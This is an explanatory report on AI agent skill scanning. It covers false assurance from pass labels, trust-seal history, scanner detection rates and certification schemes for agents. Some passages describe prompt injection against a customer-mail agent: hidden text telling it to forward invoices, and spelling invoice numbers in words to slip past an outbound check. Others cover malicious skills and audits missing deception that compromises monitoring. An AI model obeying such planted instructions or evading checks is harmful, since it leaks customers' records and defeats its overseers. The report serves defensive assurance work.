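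Some skill marketplaces have a similar weakness because they list skills without storing them. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 listed skills that pointed to seven abandoned GitHub addresses. An attacker could have registered those addresses and supplied different files under the old listings. The researchers recommended that marketplaces keep permanent copies so that users install the files the scanner examined.

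The mail company can combine the methods by pinning its skills and packages by hash, scanning each update before accepting it, and rescanning the pinned files as the scanner's rules improve. It can also require new tests whenever the agent gets a new permission. It can't pin a tool server that someone else runs, and it can pin a hosted model only if the supplier offers fixed versions. It can regularly repeat its behavior tests to look for changes in the parts it can't pin, but it may discover a change only after the agent has been answering customers with it for days.

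## False assurance: how a true pass can raise risk

Even when a pass is correct and covers the right version, it can leave the company worse off. If the manager of the mail agent installs more skills, reads them less carefully or gives them more access because they passed, the added risk may exceed the risk the scanner removed.

### What counts as false assurance

False assurance is confidence in a system's security beyond what the evidence supports. Suppose the evidence puts the risk that a passed skill is malicious at 0.7%, and the manager acts as though it were zero. The scanner may have worked exactly as its makers described, because the mistake is in the manager's estimate. Other problems with a pass need different remedies:

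| Problem | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| False certificate | A publisher puts a "Pass" image on a skill that nobody scanned | Check the pass with whoever supposedly issued it |
| Scanner error | The scanner misses a password thief of a kind it is meant to detect | Improve the scanner |
| Accepted risk | The manager knows about the 0.7% and decides that the skill is worth it | None needed, if the decision is sound |
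| False assurance | The manager takes the pass as proof that the skill is safe | Explain what the pass means |

CBS News quotes a warning from the seal company ControlScan that some businesses displayed counterfeit copies of its "Verified Secure" seal. Visitors who trusted those copies were victims of forgery. False assurance is a different problem because it can come from a genuine seal, when a visitor thinks the seal rules out a breach.

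### When labels lead to more malicious installations

In a hypothetical marketplace, 1% of skills are malicious. Without labels, each user installs 20 skills, so the expected number of malicious ones is 0.20. The marketplace then adds truthful pass labels, and a skill that passed has a 0.7% chance of being malicious, as it did with the experimental scanner that had 35% detection. Users feel safer, so they each install 60 skills, all with a pass. The expected number of malicious skills rises to 0.42, and the chance of installing at least one rises from 18% to 34%.

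Let *n*₀ be the number of skills a user installs without labels and *r*₀ the risk for each, and let *n*₁ and *r*₁ be the same quantities with labels. Labels reduce the expected number of malicious installations only if:

*n*₁ × *r*₁ < *n*₀ × *r*₀

*n*₁/*n*₀ < *r*₀/*r*₁

In other words, the number of installations has to grow by a smaller factor than the risk per installation falls. For a user who starts with 20 skills at 1% risk, the break-even point depends heavily on the scanner:

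| Risk after a pass | Factor by which the risk falls | Installations at which the benefit is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 5 | 100 |
| 0.7% | 1.43 | About 29 |
| 1.0% | 1 | 20 |

Risk can also rise when the manager installs no more skills than before. Suppose the manager used to read every skill before installing it and caught half of the malicious ones, leaving a risk of about 0.5%. If the manager stops reading skills that have a pass, the risk rises to 0.7%. Giving passed skills more permissions has a similar effect, since a malicious skill can then do more damage.

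More malicious installations don't always mean that someone made a mistake. Suppose a malicious skill costs the company $10,000, so a skill with a 0.7% chance of being malicious has an expected cost of $70. A manager who knows this and installs 40 skills worth $200 each has taken a risk that pays off on average. False assurance causes a loss if the manager believes the chance is only 0.1%, puts the expected cost at $10, and therefore installs a skill worth $30, which loses the company $40 on average.

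### How people respond to labels

Evidence from online shopping suggests that labels change behavior. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) cites research finding that merchants with seals on price-comparison sites could charge more without losing customers. The privacy-seal company TRUSTe advertised that one client had seen more registrations after adding its seal, but this is weak evidence because TRUSTe was promoting its own product. However, a seal that looks unreliable may make some customers trust a site less.

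No one appears to have published a measurement of how a pass changes the number of skills people install in AI agents or the permissions they grant. The tripling in the example is an assumption, and the real factor could be close to 1.

Scan labels may matter on skill marketplaces because users have little other information. Xiong and Zhang found that about 78% of ClawHub's listings had neither a star nor a comment in June 2026, though some users may have inspected those skills without leaving either. The researchers also found signs of privileged abilities, such as running commands or using passwords, in about 85% of the skills they could read.

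A marketplace could measure the effect by showing the label to a random half of its visitors, then comparing how many skills each half installed and what access they granted. Edelman points out that websites can already test a seal's effect on sales this way.

### Why weaker sites may want a certificate more

A famous shop gains little from a trust seal because customers already trust it. An unknown shop gains more, and a dishonest one may gain the most if the seal is easy to get. Economists call this adverse selection, which also occurs when people who expect to be ill are the most eager to buy health insurance.

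Edelman derived from Bayes' rule the condition for a certificate to be good news about a site:

P(certified | trustworthy) > P(certified | untrustworthy)

To test it, he used data from SiteAdvisor, a company that automatically checked about half a million popular websites. SiteAdvisor gave each web form its own email address to see how much junk mail followed, and it installed the programs it found on test machines to look for spyware. Edelman compared the results with the membership lists of TRUSTe and BBBOnLine, a privacy seal from the Better Business Bureau:

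| Seal | Certified sites | Untrustworthy certified sites | Untrustworthy share of uncertified sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 (5.4%) | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine | 287 | 3 (1.0%) | 2.5% |

TRUSTe had certified 0.38% of the untrustworthy sites and 0.17% of the trustworthy ones, so sites with its seal were more likely to be untrustworthy than sites without it. The difference remained statistically significant after Edelman adjusted for site popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with web forms or downloads.

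BBBOnLine's better result is less certain. It is based on three untrustworthy sites, and the estimated difference was in the opposite direction among sites with forms or downloads. Neither difference was statistically significant.

TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of Edelman's study. It said 12% of applicants did not earn certification and every certified site had first had to make changes. Both statements could be true without contradicting Edelman, because a site may improve to qualify and still be worse than the average site that never applied.

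A better objection is that Edelman and TRUSTe measured different things. TRUSTe's rules dealt mainly with privacy policies and did not limit how many emails a site sent or forbid it to bundle advertising software. A site could therefore deserve its certificate and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. A true certificate creates false assurance in this way, since many visitors presumably took the seal as a sign of honest business. Edelman disclosed that he served on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

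Edelman suggests that sites keep paying for worthless seals because some customers never learn to ignore them and others learn slowly, judging a seal's current members by its earlier ones. None of TRUSTe's early members were sites that SiteAdvisor later rated untrustworthy, but by January 2006 such sites made up 3.4% of TRUSTe's 1,554 members.

Adverse selection should be weaker on marketplaces that scan every skill, because publishers don't decide whether to apply. Van Goethem and colleagues found no systematic difference between sites with and without seals, so certified sites are not always the worse ones. But a publisher with no reputation gains more from a pass than a well-known company does, and has more reason to keep revising a skill until it passes.

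### Choosing a lenient vendor

A company that pays for its own examination can take its business elsewhere. TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year for a certificate and lost the fee if it refused one. Edelman reports that TRUSTe received 3,416 complaints from 2003 onward and decided that none required a member to change anything.

Payment-card scanning has the same conflict of interest. Vaas (2007), in *Security Experts*, interviewed Jeremiah Grossman, whose company WhiteHat Security was an approved scanning vendor. Some of his customers wanted to argue about the severity of flaws because they needed a pass. "We sent them to another vendor we thought would pass them more easily," he said. Rich Mogull, an independent consultant, said companies told vendors they would go elsewhere if the scan was too tough.

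Grossman had a commercial reason to criticize cheap scans, but a vendor would not boast about sending customers to a more lenient competitor. Neither man gave figures, so their accounts show that companies shopped for leniency but not how many did.

Bob Russo, then general manager of the payment-card council, replied that vendors' tools had to pass an "arduous" test. He also said that the council did not investigate breaches and did not intend to investigate the assessors of breached merchants. The council told Rahaman and colleagues that by 2019 it was warning or removing vendors after complaints, so Grossman's statement that lenient vendors faced no penalties may no longer hold.

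A pass from a good scanner can be much less reliable if the shop tried several vendors and reported only the best result. Suppose a shop has a serious flaw that each of five vendors would detect 80% of the time. If their misses are independent, the chance that at least one vendor passes the shop is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The shop's bank sees only the pass. The chance would be lower if the vendors tended to miss the same flaws, and higher if one of them deliberately overlooked findings.

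### Seals on sites that had failed

When a site failed its scan, most of the seal sellers that Van Goethem and colleagues studied hid the seal and put no warning in its place. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, alleged in a lawsuit that ControlScan went further (*Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief*, 2010).

The FTC alleged that ControlScan let a site display a "Registered Member" seal when a scan found an actual or potential severe vulnerability that disqualified it from the "Verified Secure" seal. The "Registered Member" seal showed a prize ribbon, and visitors who clicked on it read that the site was working towards meeting the payment-card standard. In many cases, ControlScan had not checked whether the site was fixing anything. The site could keep the seal indefinitely.

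In these cases, the scanner worked as intended and found a possible severe flaw, but the seal that ControlScan chose to show gave visitors false assurance.

All of ControlScan's seals displayed the current date, usually beside the word "verified". ControlScan scanned sites with the "Verified Secure" seal once a week, so a visitor could see today's date on a result that was six days old. Another seal told visitors they could "shop in confidence", although ControlScan had often checked only the company's address, ownership and domain registration. ControlScan also gave a "Privacy Reviewed" seal to companies whose lack of a privacy policy had disqualified them from a better one.

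The FTC (2010) settled with ControlScan and its founder, who agreed to give up $102,000. The order barred the company from misrepresenting how or how often it verified sites, and required it to notify its seal customers.

The Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014) reports that the FTC accused TRUSTe of failing to carry out annual reviews of sites with its seal. The FTC also objected that TRUSTe had let websites call it a nonprofit after it became a for-profit business in 2008. TRUSTe settled for $200,000 without admitting wrongdoing. According to Arent Fox's *Privacy Seal Provider Settles with FTC over Misrepresentation Charges*, it also had to report to the FTC on its children's privacy seal for ten years.

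Both cases concern labels that the FTC considered deceptive. They offer less guidance on accurate labels that people misread, which are probably more common on skill marketplaces.

### How skill marketplaces word a pass

The wording varies widely. Tessl, a registry of skills, reports what its scan found, while Palo Alto Networks' *Review Skill Scan Results*, a guide to a scanner for companies, describes a pass as a recommendation:

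| Marketplace or scanner | What the user sees | What the result means |
|---|---|---|
| Tessl | "Passed", "No findings from the security scan" | The scan reported nothing |
| OpenClaw's ClawHub, scan status | "clean" | The scan found no issue serious enough to block the skill |
| ClawHub, static analysis | "No suspicious patterns detected" | The code matched no suspicious pattern |
| skills.sh | "Pass", "SAFE" | The scanner rated the risk as low, but may still list some |
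| Palo Alto Networks | "Allowed" | The skill passed the company's blocking rules and is "recommended for use" under them |

ClawHub's wording for static analysis matches the evidence most closely, and according to the same page, its review does not run the skill. "Clean" and "SAFE" are more likely to mislead, because they describe the skill instead of the scan. The word "audit" is also more likely to mislead, because it suggests that a person examined the skill. ClawHub (2026) labels one skill "Audited by VirusTotal", and another listing has the label "Audited by Static analysis".

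A scanner's label can also differ from its findings. On 6 May 2026, one scanner on skills.sh gave a skill for managing websites a "Pass" and the risk level "SAFE", although its detailed report said that the skill reads outside content that could contain malicious instructions (skills.sh, *vercel-skill*, 2026). On the same day, Snyk's scanner rated the skill a medium risk for essentially the same reason (skills.sh, 2026). The scanners agreed about the facts, but a user who read only the first label would not have learned of the danger.

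Labels can also be too alarming. In skills.sh's *vercel-automation* (2026), a scanner marked a skill "Fail" and "Malware", though according to its explanation there were no "obvious malware indicators". Users who see many labels like this may start to ignore the justified ones.

Large numbers can make a narrow result look stronger. ClawHub's *Skill Review* examines a skill that compiles security reports on other skills. VirusTotal's result was "65/65 vendors flagged this skill as clean". The antivirus products were looking mainly for malware, but a user could easily read the result as 65 independent opinions that the skill was safe. SkillSpector reported six issues with the same skill, including two high-severity findings about its use of a stored access key. The key served a legitimate feature, so the skill was probably not malicious, but the review still warned that the skill did not fully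 disclose its behavior.

The marketplaces publish warnings, but not always beside the label. Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh* says the audits help developers "use skills with confidence", while skills.sh's *Terms of use* say the site cannot guarantee the safety of any skill. Koc and colleagues treat the accuracy of ClawHub's scanners as unknown, and none of the labels in the table comes with a detection rate.

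If Anthropic's scan of a skill that an organization uploads finds nothing concerning, the skill installs without a badge or any other extra message, though administrators can look up the result. Doubtful skills get a warning that the user has to acknowledge, and malicious ones are blocked. Some users may still assume that any skill that installs must be safe, but this design encourages that assumption less than a badge would.

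### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026, an anonymous writer accused Delve, a startup that sells compliance software, of helping companies obtain fabricated security reports (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). The writer, who claims to have worked at one of Delve's customers, alleges that Delve wrote auditors' conclusions in advance and that audit firms approved them without real checks. The writer also says that Delve gave their company a public page of security measures before the company had done any compliance work. According to the post, the page listed a vulnerability scan and a penetration test, but the company only ever did the scan.

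Delve denied the accusations. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* says that independent, licensed auditors test customers' controls and issue the reports, and that its pre-filled documents are templates for customers to edit. In a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik wrote as chief executive that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". He announced free repeat audits and the removal of some audit firms. He also said the posts contained fabricated claims and were part of a smear campaign using stolen data.

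IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) treats the allegations as unproven. If they are true, the reports were false certificates, and explaining more clearly what a report means would not have helped. IANS notes that companies that relied on flawed certificates may bear the liability.

### When imperfect scanning still lowers risk

A strong argument for scanning is that even an imperfect scanner costs very little and removes common threats that users would otherwise face. OpenClaw has every ClawHub skill scanned and blocks the ones flagged as malicious, which protects even users who never read a label. TechInformed reports that VirusTotal had detected "hundreds" of malicious OpenClaw skills within days. In 2007, Mogull made a similar concession about the payment-card rules he criticized, saying that they had made retailers take another look at security and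 that many large ones had begun encrypting data in their stores.

In the invented marketplace, blocking flagged skills without showing a badge would lower the risk that a skill is malicious from 1% to 0.7%. If users still installed 20 skills each, the expected number of malicious ones per user would fall from 0.20 to 0.14. Only users' reaction to a badge could turn this reduction into an increase.

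The argument therefore holds when people behave much as they would have without the scan. With a good enough scanner, it holds even if they become much less careful. If four fifths of malicious skills contained well-known malware and the scanner caught all of it, the risk per skill would fall from 1% to about 0.2%. Users could then install four times as many skills and still be safer than without the scan.

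A pass can raise risk when it replaces a check that worked better, such as a careful reading of each skill. As attackers learn to get past the scanner, the scan also does less to offset the danger from any extra skills that users install.

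## Justified assurance: what scans can certify and what must be added

A company can use scans without false assurance if it knows which claims a passing scan establishes and which need other evidence. A scan can certify a claim that only restates what the scanner checked, but customers and managers usually want to know something broader, such as whether the agent will keep their invoices private.

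### Claims a scan can certify, support or not reach

For the mail agent, the claims divide roughly like this:

| Claim | What a scan can do | What the claim also depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The listed checks ran on version 1.2 of the refund skill | Certify it | A hash of the files and a record that every check finished |
| No package in the agent's inventory is on a given list of flawed packages | Certify it | A complete inventory and the date of the list |
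| No text in the files matches the listed patterns for passwords and keys | Certify it | Files that the scanner can read |
| A past failure did not return in the test that first revealed it | Certify it | Enough repeat trials, since a model's responses vary |
| The skill has no flaw of the listed kinds | Support it | A measured detection rate for each kind |
| The skill is not malicious | Support it | Both error rates and the base rate |
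| The agent resists hidden instructions | Support it | Realistic attacks and a reliable judge |
| The agent sends each customer's records only to that customer | Not reach it | Permissions, combinations of skills, and messages nobody has written yet |
| An employee really reviews each large refund | Not reach it | Observation of the employee's work |
| Nobody will break in | Not reach it | Stolen passwords and attackers' future methods |

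Even the claims that a scan can certify need careful wording. A scanner that looks for passwords can certify that nothing matched its patterns, not that the files contain no passwords. A pattern can reliably find access keys that begin with a fixed prefix, as those from large online services often do, but no pattern will recognize "sunshine7" in a comment as the mailbox password. Similarly, checking the inventory against a list of flawed packages will miss a flawed package that the mail server downloads at start-up and that is missing from the inventory.

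Evidence from outside the scan can change the verdict on a skill. ClawHub's automated review rated 206 skills malicious, and Koc and colleagues report that 50 of them had no flag from any of the three scanners. The review relied on other information, such as where each skill came from and the marketplace's moderation records. Some of these verdicts may be wrong, but a marketplace that blocked only flagged skills would have let all 50 through.

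### Measuring a scanner with planted flaws

To use a pass as support for a broader claim, the company needs the scanner's detection rate on material like its own. It can measure the rate by planting flaws, which software engineers call error seeding:

1. Make 50 altered copies of the company's own skills and tool descriptions, with one flaw in each.
2. Run each copy in an isolated version of the agent to confirm that the flaw works.
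3. Mix the copies with unaltered ones and scan them all with the settings the company normally uses.
4. Count a planted flaw as found only if a finding points to it, and count the flags on unaltered copies as false alarms.

Someone other than the scanner's maker should choose the flaws used to test it and replace them between tests. Otherwise the maker can tune the scanner to find those particular flaws.

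Suppose the scanner finds 30 of the 50, a detection rate of 60%. Fifty flaws are a small sample, so the true rate for flaws of this kind could be higher or lower. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of plausible rates, where *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of planted flaws and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

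With *p* = 0.6 and *n* = 50, the interval runs from about 46% to 72%. At the lower end, the scanner misses more than half of the flaws, and at the upper end, it misses just over a quarter. If the company planted four times as many flaws and the scanner found 120 of the 200, the interval would narrow to about 53–67%, which is about half as wide.

The detection rate also gives an estimate of how many real flaws remain. If the scanner detects 60% of real flaws and finds 12 in the same skills, the skills contain about 20 (12/0.6), so about eight remain undetected. The ends of the rate's interval give totals of 17 and 26, and the full uncertainty is wider because this range leaves out chance variation in the number found.

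This estimate assumes that real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, which is often doubtful. People plant the flaws they can think of, and the scanner's makers have probably thought of the same ones. The estimate also depends on the mix of planted flaws. Suppose the scanner found 24 of 28 flaws in code, 6 of 12 in written instructions, and none of 10 that required two skills to act together. The overall rate of 60% combines rates of 86%, 50% and 0%, and it would be a poor estimate for a company whose real flaws were mostly in combinations of skills. The separate rates are more useful because they show where the company needs another method.

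### Estimating unseen flaws from overlap

The company can also estimate how many flaws remain without planting any, by applying the ecologists' method for counting fish to two searches of the same system. Suppose one search finds 20 confirmed flaws, another finds 15, and six appear in both lists. The estimated total is then 50:

20 × 15 / 6 = 50

Together the searches found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 different flaws, so an estimated 21 remain unseen, for a total of 50. The estimate is unstable when the overlap is small. With five flaws in common instead of six, the estimated total would be 60, and with seven it would be about 43.

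Shared blind spots cause a worse error. Suppose the system has 100 flaws, of which 50 are in places neither scanner can read. Of the other 50, the first scanner finds 40% and the second finds 30%, independently. They find 20 and 15 flaws, with 50 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 6 in common. These are the same numbers as before, so the estimated total is again 50. But 71 flaws remain unseen instead of 21, and no one could tell this from the two lists.

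The error is smaller, but in the same direction, when some flaws are merely harder than others for both scanners. Let *p* and *q* be the two scanners' chances of finding a particular flaw, and let *N* be the true number of flaws. The estimate then comes out near:

*N* × (mean *p* × mean *q*) / (mean *p* × mean *q* + covariance of *p* and *q*)

If the scanners tend to find the same flaws, the covariance is positive and the estimate is too low. In the example, the means are 0.2 and 0.15, so their product is 0.03. The covariance is also 0.03, which halves the estimate. On WackoPicko, the same bias gave an estimate of nine flaws when there were sixteen. If two scanners specialize in different flaws, the covariance is negative and the estimate is too high.

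The method also fails if the company applies it to unchecked flags. In the ClawHub data, VirusTotal flagged 5,225 skills, SkillSpector flagged 32,856, and both flagged 3,286. The formula would give about 52,000 bad skills out of 67,453, twice as many as ClawHub's own review rated suspicious or malicious.

If two scanners work in similar ways, the company should treat the estimate from confirmed findings as a minimum. Having a person read the skills would give a better comparison than running a second scanner, because a person is less likely to miss the same problems as the first scanner.

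### An assurance case for the mail agent

An assurance case is a written argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence and assumptions behind it. Engineers have long written similar documents, called safety cases, for railways and nuclear plants. The writer states the main claim, divides it into supporting claims that would together make it true, gives the evidence for each, and records what could make each one false.

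The main claim here is that for the next six months, with these three skills and this mail server, the agent will send each customer's records only to that customer. The company could argue for it like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| While handling a message, the agent can open only one customer's records | The database's access rules, and a tester's failed attempts to open other records with the agent's login | An old archive that the rules don't cover |
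| The agent can send data only to that customer's address on file | A rule in the mail server, a block on other network traffic, and attempts to get past both | A stranger who has changed the address on file |
| Nothing from one conversation remains for the next | A program that clears the agent's memory and notes, and an inspection after test messages | A skill that saves notes somewhere else |
| The running agent has the parts and settings that the company examined | Hashes, scan reports and a record of changes | A package that the server loads from outside the hashed files |

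If all four supporting claims are true, the main claim follows. None of them requires the model to resist a hostile instruction. If a stranger used hidden text to tell the agent to forward the last fifty invoices to an outside address, the agent might try to obey, but it could not open the other customers' invoices or send anything to that address. The scan contributes mainly to the last row.

Writing the case out can expose gaps that no scan would report. A first draft might have limited only email, leaving a skill's script able to send a record over the web. The third row would rule out the two skills that share working notes, even though each passed its own scan.

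How the rules work together also matters. Suppose the agent confuses two customers called Anna Weber. If both rules use the same customer number, the wrong Anna receives the reply, but the records in it are her own. If the agent looks up the records by name and takes the address from the incoming message, one Anna receives the other's invoice. The reply should also not quote the incoming message, which might be from the other Anna.

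An assurance case can create false assurance. Its writer usually wants the agent approved and may collect evidence for each claim without looking hard for evidence against it. Someone who has no stake in the approval should therefore try to disprove each claim. The case also stops being valid if a new skill or permission makes one of its claims false.

### Evidence that a scan cannot give

Limits on permissions reduce the damage an agent can do, regardless of the model's output. But a useful agent needs some permissions, and an attacker can misuse them. If the mail agent may grant refunds of up to $50 without approval, an attacker who gets 200 of them takes $10,000, so the company also needs a daily limit. Employee approval is also fallible, because someone who has to approve 300 replies a day will probably stop reading them closely.

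The company can also design the agent so that untrusted text can't control its actions. A model with no tools reads the customer's message and fills in a form with an order number and one of five request types. An ordinary program, which never receives the message, checks the form and chooses the action. A hidden instruction to forward invoices has no effect because the form has no field for it.

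The attacker can still influence what goes in the form. A stranger could have the model enter someone else's order number and select "refund", so the program has to check who is entitled to the refund. If the developers add a free-text field for unusual requests and pass its contents to a model with tools, the attacker can use the original route again. Without that field, an employee has to handle every request that doesn't fit the form. This design therefore suits routine customer service better than an assistant that has to do whatever its owner asks.

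Expert testers can work out what an application is supposed to prevent, as the students did on WackoPicko, but they can cover only what they have time to try. They may also share the system's weaknesses, a point that *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) makes about a risk toolkit the British government published in September. The toolkit calls for outside experts who are independent of the project team, but does not specify whether they may rely on the same technical base, or "substrate", as the system they test. If testers generate their attacks with the same model that runs the mail agent, they may miss attacks that the model would not generate.

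Monitoring covers the messages that actually arrive, including attacks nobody anticipated. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which three US agencies published in October 2026, lists monitoring agents and checking the monitors as separate practices.

NIST, NSA and CISA wrote these voluntary practices mainly for organizations that train or evaluate very capable agents, but say the practices may also apply to companies that use such agents.

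The mail company could test its monitor by inventing a customer, planting a weekly reply that discloses the customer's invoice, and confirming that an alarm follows. Even a monitor that passes this test cannot stop the first leak if it reads replies after the agent has sent them, so the company may prefer to hold any reply with an attachment until the monitor has checked it. False alarms limit how sensitive the monitor can be. At 2,000 replies a day, a false positive rate of 1% would give an employee about 20 harmless replies to investigate every day.

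Incident records show which failures have happened in real use, and the company can turn each one into a repeatable test. An empty record is weaker evidence than it looks. If one message in 1,000 is hostile, 200,000 messages include only about 200 hostile ones. Having no known incidents among those 200 is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 1.5% on hostile messages, and some failures may have gone unnoticed.

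The definition of an incident also affects what the record contains. NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker directed. That suits their purpose, but a mail company using that definition would leave out every successful prompt injection. The company should record those too, along with attacks that a safeguard stopped at the last moment.

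Combining these measures helps most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose the model obeys 0.3% of hostile messages and a check on outgoing mail misses 5% of leaks. If the failures are independent, only 0.015% of hostile messages cause a leak. But an attacker who controls the model can also tell it to spell out the invoice numbers in words, which the check may not recognize. The leak rate could then be close to 0.3%, the same as without the check.

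### Certification schemes for AI agents

Few buyers can examine all this evidence themselves, so several organizations offer or propose to do it for them. Their schemes differ greatly in what an examiner looks at:

| Scheme | What the examiner looks at | Who examines | How often | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | The agent's responses to attacks, and the company's controls | AIUC and an accredited auditor | Tests at least every three months | A certificate; buyers should ask for the audit report |
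| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organization manages its AI systems | A certification body | Usually every year, in a three-year cycle | A certificate that states its scope |
| NIST's work on agents | Nothing yet for a certificate | Companies apply the guidance themselves | No fixed schedule | The guidance |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* (a proposal) | An AI developer's systems and practices | Independent auditors | From one audit of a few weeks to continuous checks | A summary or an edited report |

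AIUC-1, a standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), comes closest to testing the agent a customer will use. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, AIUC first helps an applicant fix gaps. It then attacks the agent with prompt injections and tries to make it leak data and call tools unsafely, and an audit determines whether the evidence meets the standard. Sensiba, a provisionally accredited AIUC-1 auditor, says that the auditor reviews production code, settings and logs, and that the agent is tested with thousands of hostile prompts. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* provides the part of the audit that covers policies and operational controls.

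CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists several kinds of test that third parties must repeat at least every three months, including tests for harmful and out-of-scope outputs. AIUC also revises the standard every quarter, according to Fin's glossary entry *AIUC-1 Certification*. Quarterly testing is frequent for a certificate, but an agent can change many times between tests. If the mail agent had 30 skills that each changed once a month, about 90 changes would occur between tests.

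AIUC-1 also sets a level of performance that the agent must reach. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compares it with ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's general AI risk framework and STAR for AI, another certification standard, and finds that the other three set no benchmarks. The paper discloses a conflict of interest. If the comparison is right, an organization could run the reliability tests that ISO/IEC 42001 requires, get poor results, and still obtain a certificate.

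The main concern about AIUC-1 is independence. AIUC wrote the standard, accredits the auditors, helps applicants prepare and runs the attacks. In payment-card scanning, by comparison, the council approves the vendors but does not scan the shops. If AIUC also insures an agent, it stands to lose money by passing a weak one, which gives it a reason to test strictly. Outside involvement is growing. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the American accountants' institute has joined AIUC to offer a certification, which the partners call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents.

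*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives evidence of the process an organization uses to govern its AI, and that a separate engagement is needed to examine what a particular system does. The mail company could therefore have clear responsibilities, regular risk reviews and a valid certificate while its agent leaked invoices. The certificate would still be useful evidence that someone is responsible for finding and fixing the leak.

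Another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, governs the bodies that issue these certificates. iTeh Standards' summary, *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, lists requirements for impartiality, auditors' competence and audit planning. *Who Audits Whom* objects that the standard does not address the evidence auditors use or whether they share a technical base with the system. The paper also cites a British regulator's finding that none of the country's six largest accounting firms formally monitored how automated tools affected audit quality. If an auditor relies on a scanner without measuring its performance, everyone who trusts the audit is exposed to the problems the scanner missed.

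NIST has published guidance on agents but no scheme under which an agent can pass. It launched its agent standards work in February 2026. *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes voluntary guidelines, open protocols and research, including security evaluations that would help consumers compare agents. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* will adapt the government's catalogue of security controls to AI, with one version for single agents and another for groups of agents. Both versions were still proposals in October. NIST says organizations can adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

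A September executive order told US agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the titles of these documents can mislead. The mail agent counts as super intelligence under this usage. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, with comments open until 18 December. Shared terms would make certificates easier to compare, since two vendors that claim to test for "prompt injection" may currently mean different attacks.

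Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose audits of the companies that develop the most advanced models. They define four assurance levels and state what an audit at each level would miss:

| Level | Typical time and access | What the audit could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months, with access mainly from outside | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
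| 2 | Months, with some internal access, documents and interviews | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years, with full access to the models | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous, with checks on the computing hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

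In January, Brundage and colleagues thought only the first level was achievable immediately and expected the second to be achievable within months. They called their cost estimates very uncertain. Two of the paper's many contributors work for AIUC, which would benefit from wider demand for audits.

These audits could supply evidence about the model the mail company buys, but they would not cover the company's own skills or permissions. From the second level upward, auditors would confirm that the model they examined is the one customers receive. Under the proposal, auditors would also state the conditions on which their findings depend, and the findings would lapse automatically if a key condition stopped holding after the audit.

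### Rewriting a misleading certificate

An invented certificate for the mail agent might read:

> AI SECURITY CERTIFIED. This agent has passed a comprehensive security audit. No vulnerabilities found. Safe for business use.

Suppose the evidence behind it is a single scan of the agent's skills. An accurate certificate, using the measurements from the planted-flaw test, would be longer:

| Item | Wording |
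|---|---|
| Scope | The instructions and scripts of the refund, parcel and complaint skills |
| Version | Refund 1.2, parcel 2.0 and complaint 1.4, with the hash of each |
| Method | One inspection of the files on 1 December 2026 with ExampleScan 4.1, its rules of that date and a named language model; nobody ran the skills |
| Result | No finding above low severity; three low-severity findings, listed in full overleaf |
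| Measured detection rate | 30 of 50 planted flaws (60%; 95% interval 46–72%): 24 of 28 in code, 6 of 12 in written instructions, 0 of 10 that required two skills |
| False positive rate | 8 of 80 unaltered skills (10%) |
| Exclusions | The agent's model and permissions, the mail server, customers' messages, and web pages that the skills read |
| Expiry | 1 March 2027, or immediately if any of the three skills changes |
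| Issuer | The maker of ExampleScan, which the agent's owner paid; current status on the issuer's public register |

The method has to be this specific because changing the model or threshold can completely change a scanner's detection rate. Koc and colleagues recommend that future releases of their data record the time of each run and the versions of the scanner and any model or policy. The public register lets a buyer check whether the issuer has withdrawn the certificate. PCI SSC keeps a similar public list of scanning vendors, marks those that have violated its requirements as "In Remediation", and advises clients to check the list each time they hire a vendor.

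Most users will read only a label, so the issuer also needs a short version: "Scanned 1 December 2026. No serious finding in version 1.2. This scanner finds about 60% of test flaws." Some readers may wrongly conclude that the skill has a 40% chance of being malicious. If the scanner also catches about 60% of malicious skills, and 1% of all skills are malicious, a skill that passes has about a 0.4% chance of being malicious. A marketplace could test several wordings on users and keep the one that leads to the most accurate estimates of risk.

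### The cost of better evidence

Not every agent needs the same evidence, which helps a small company that can't afford all of it for an agent that answers mail. If the agent only drafts replies for an employee to send, a scan and a few behavior tests may be enough. Brundage and colleagues accept the same trade-off for audits, and consider lower levels of assurance appropriate where a mistake by the auditors would do less harm.

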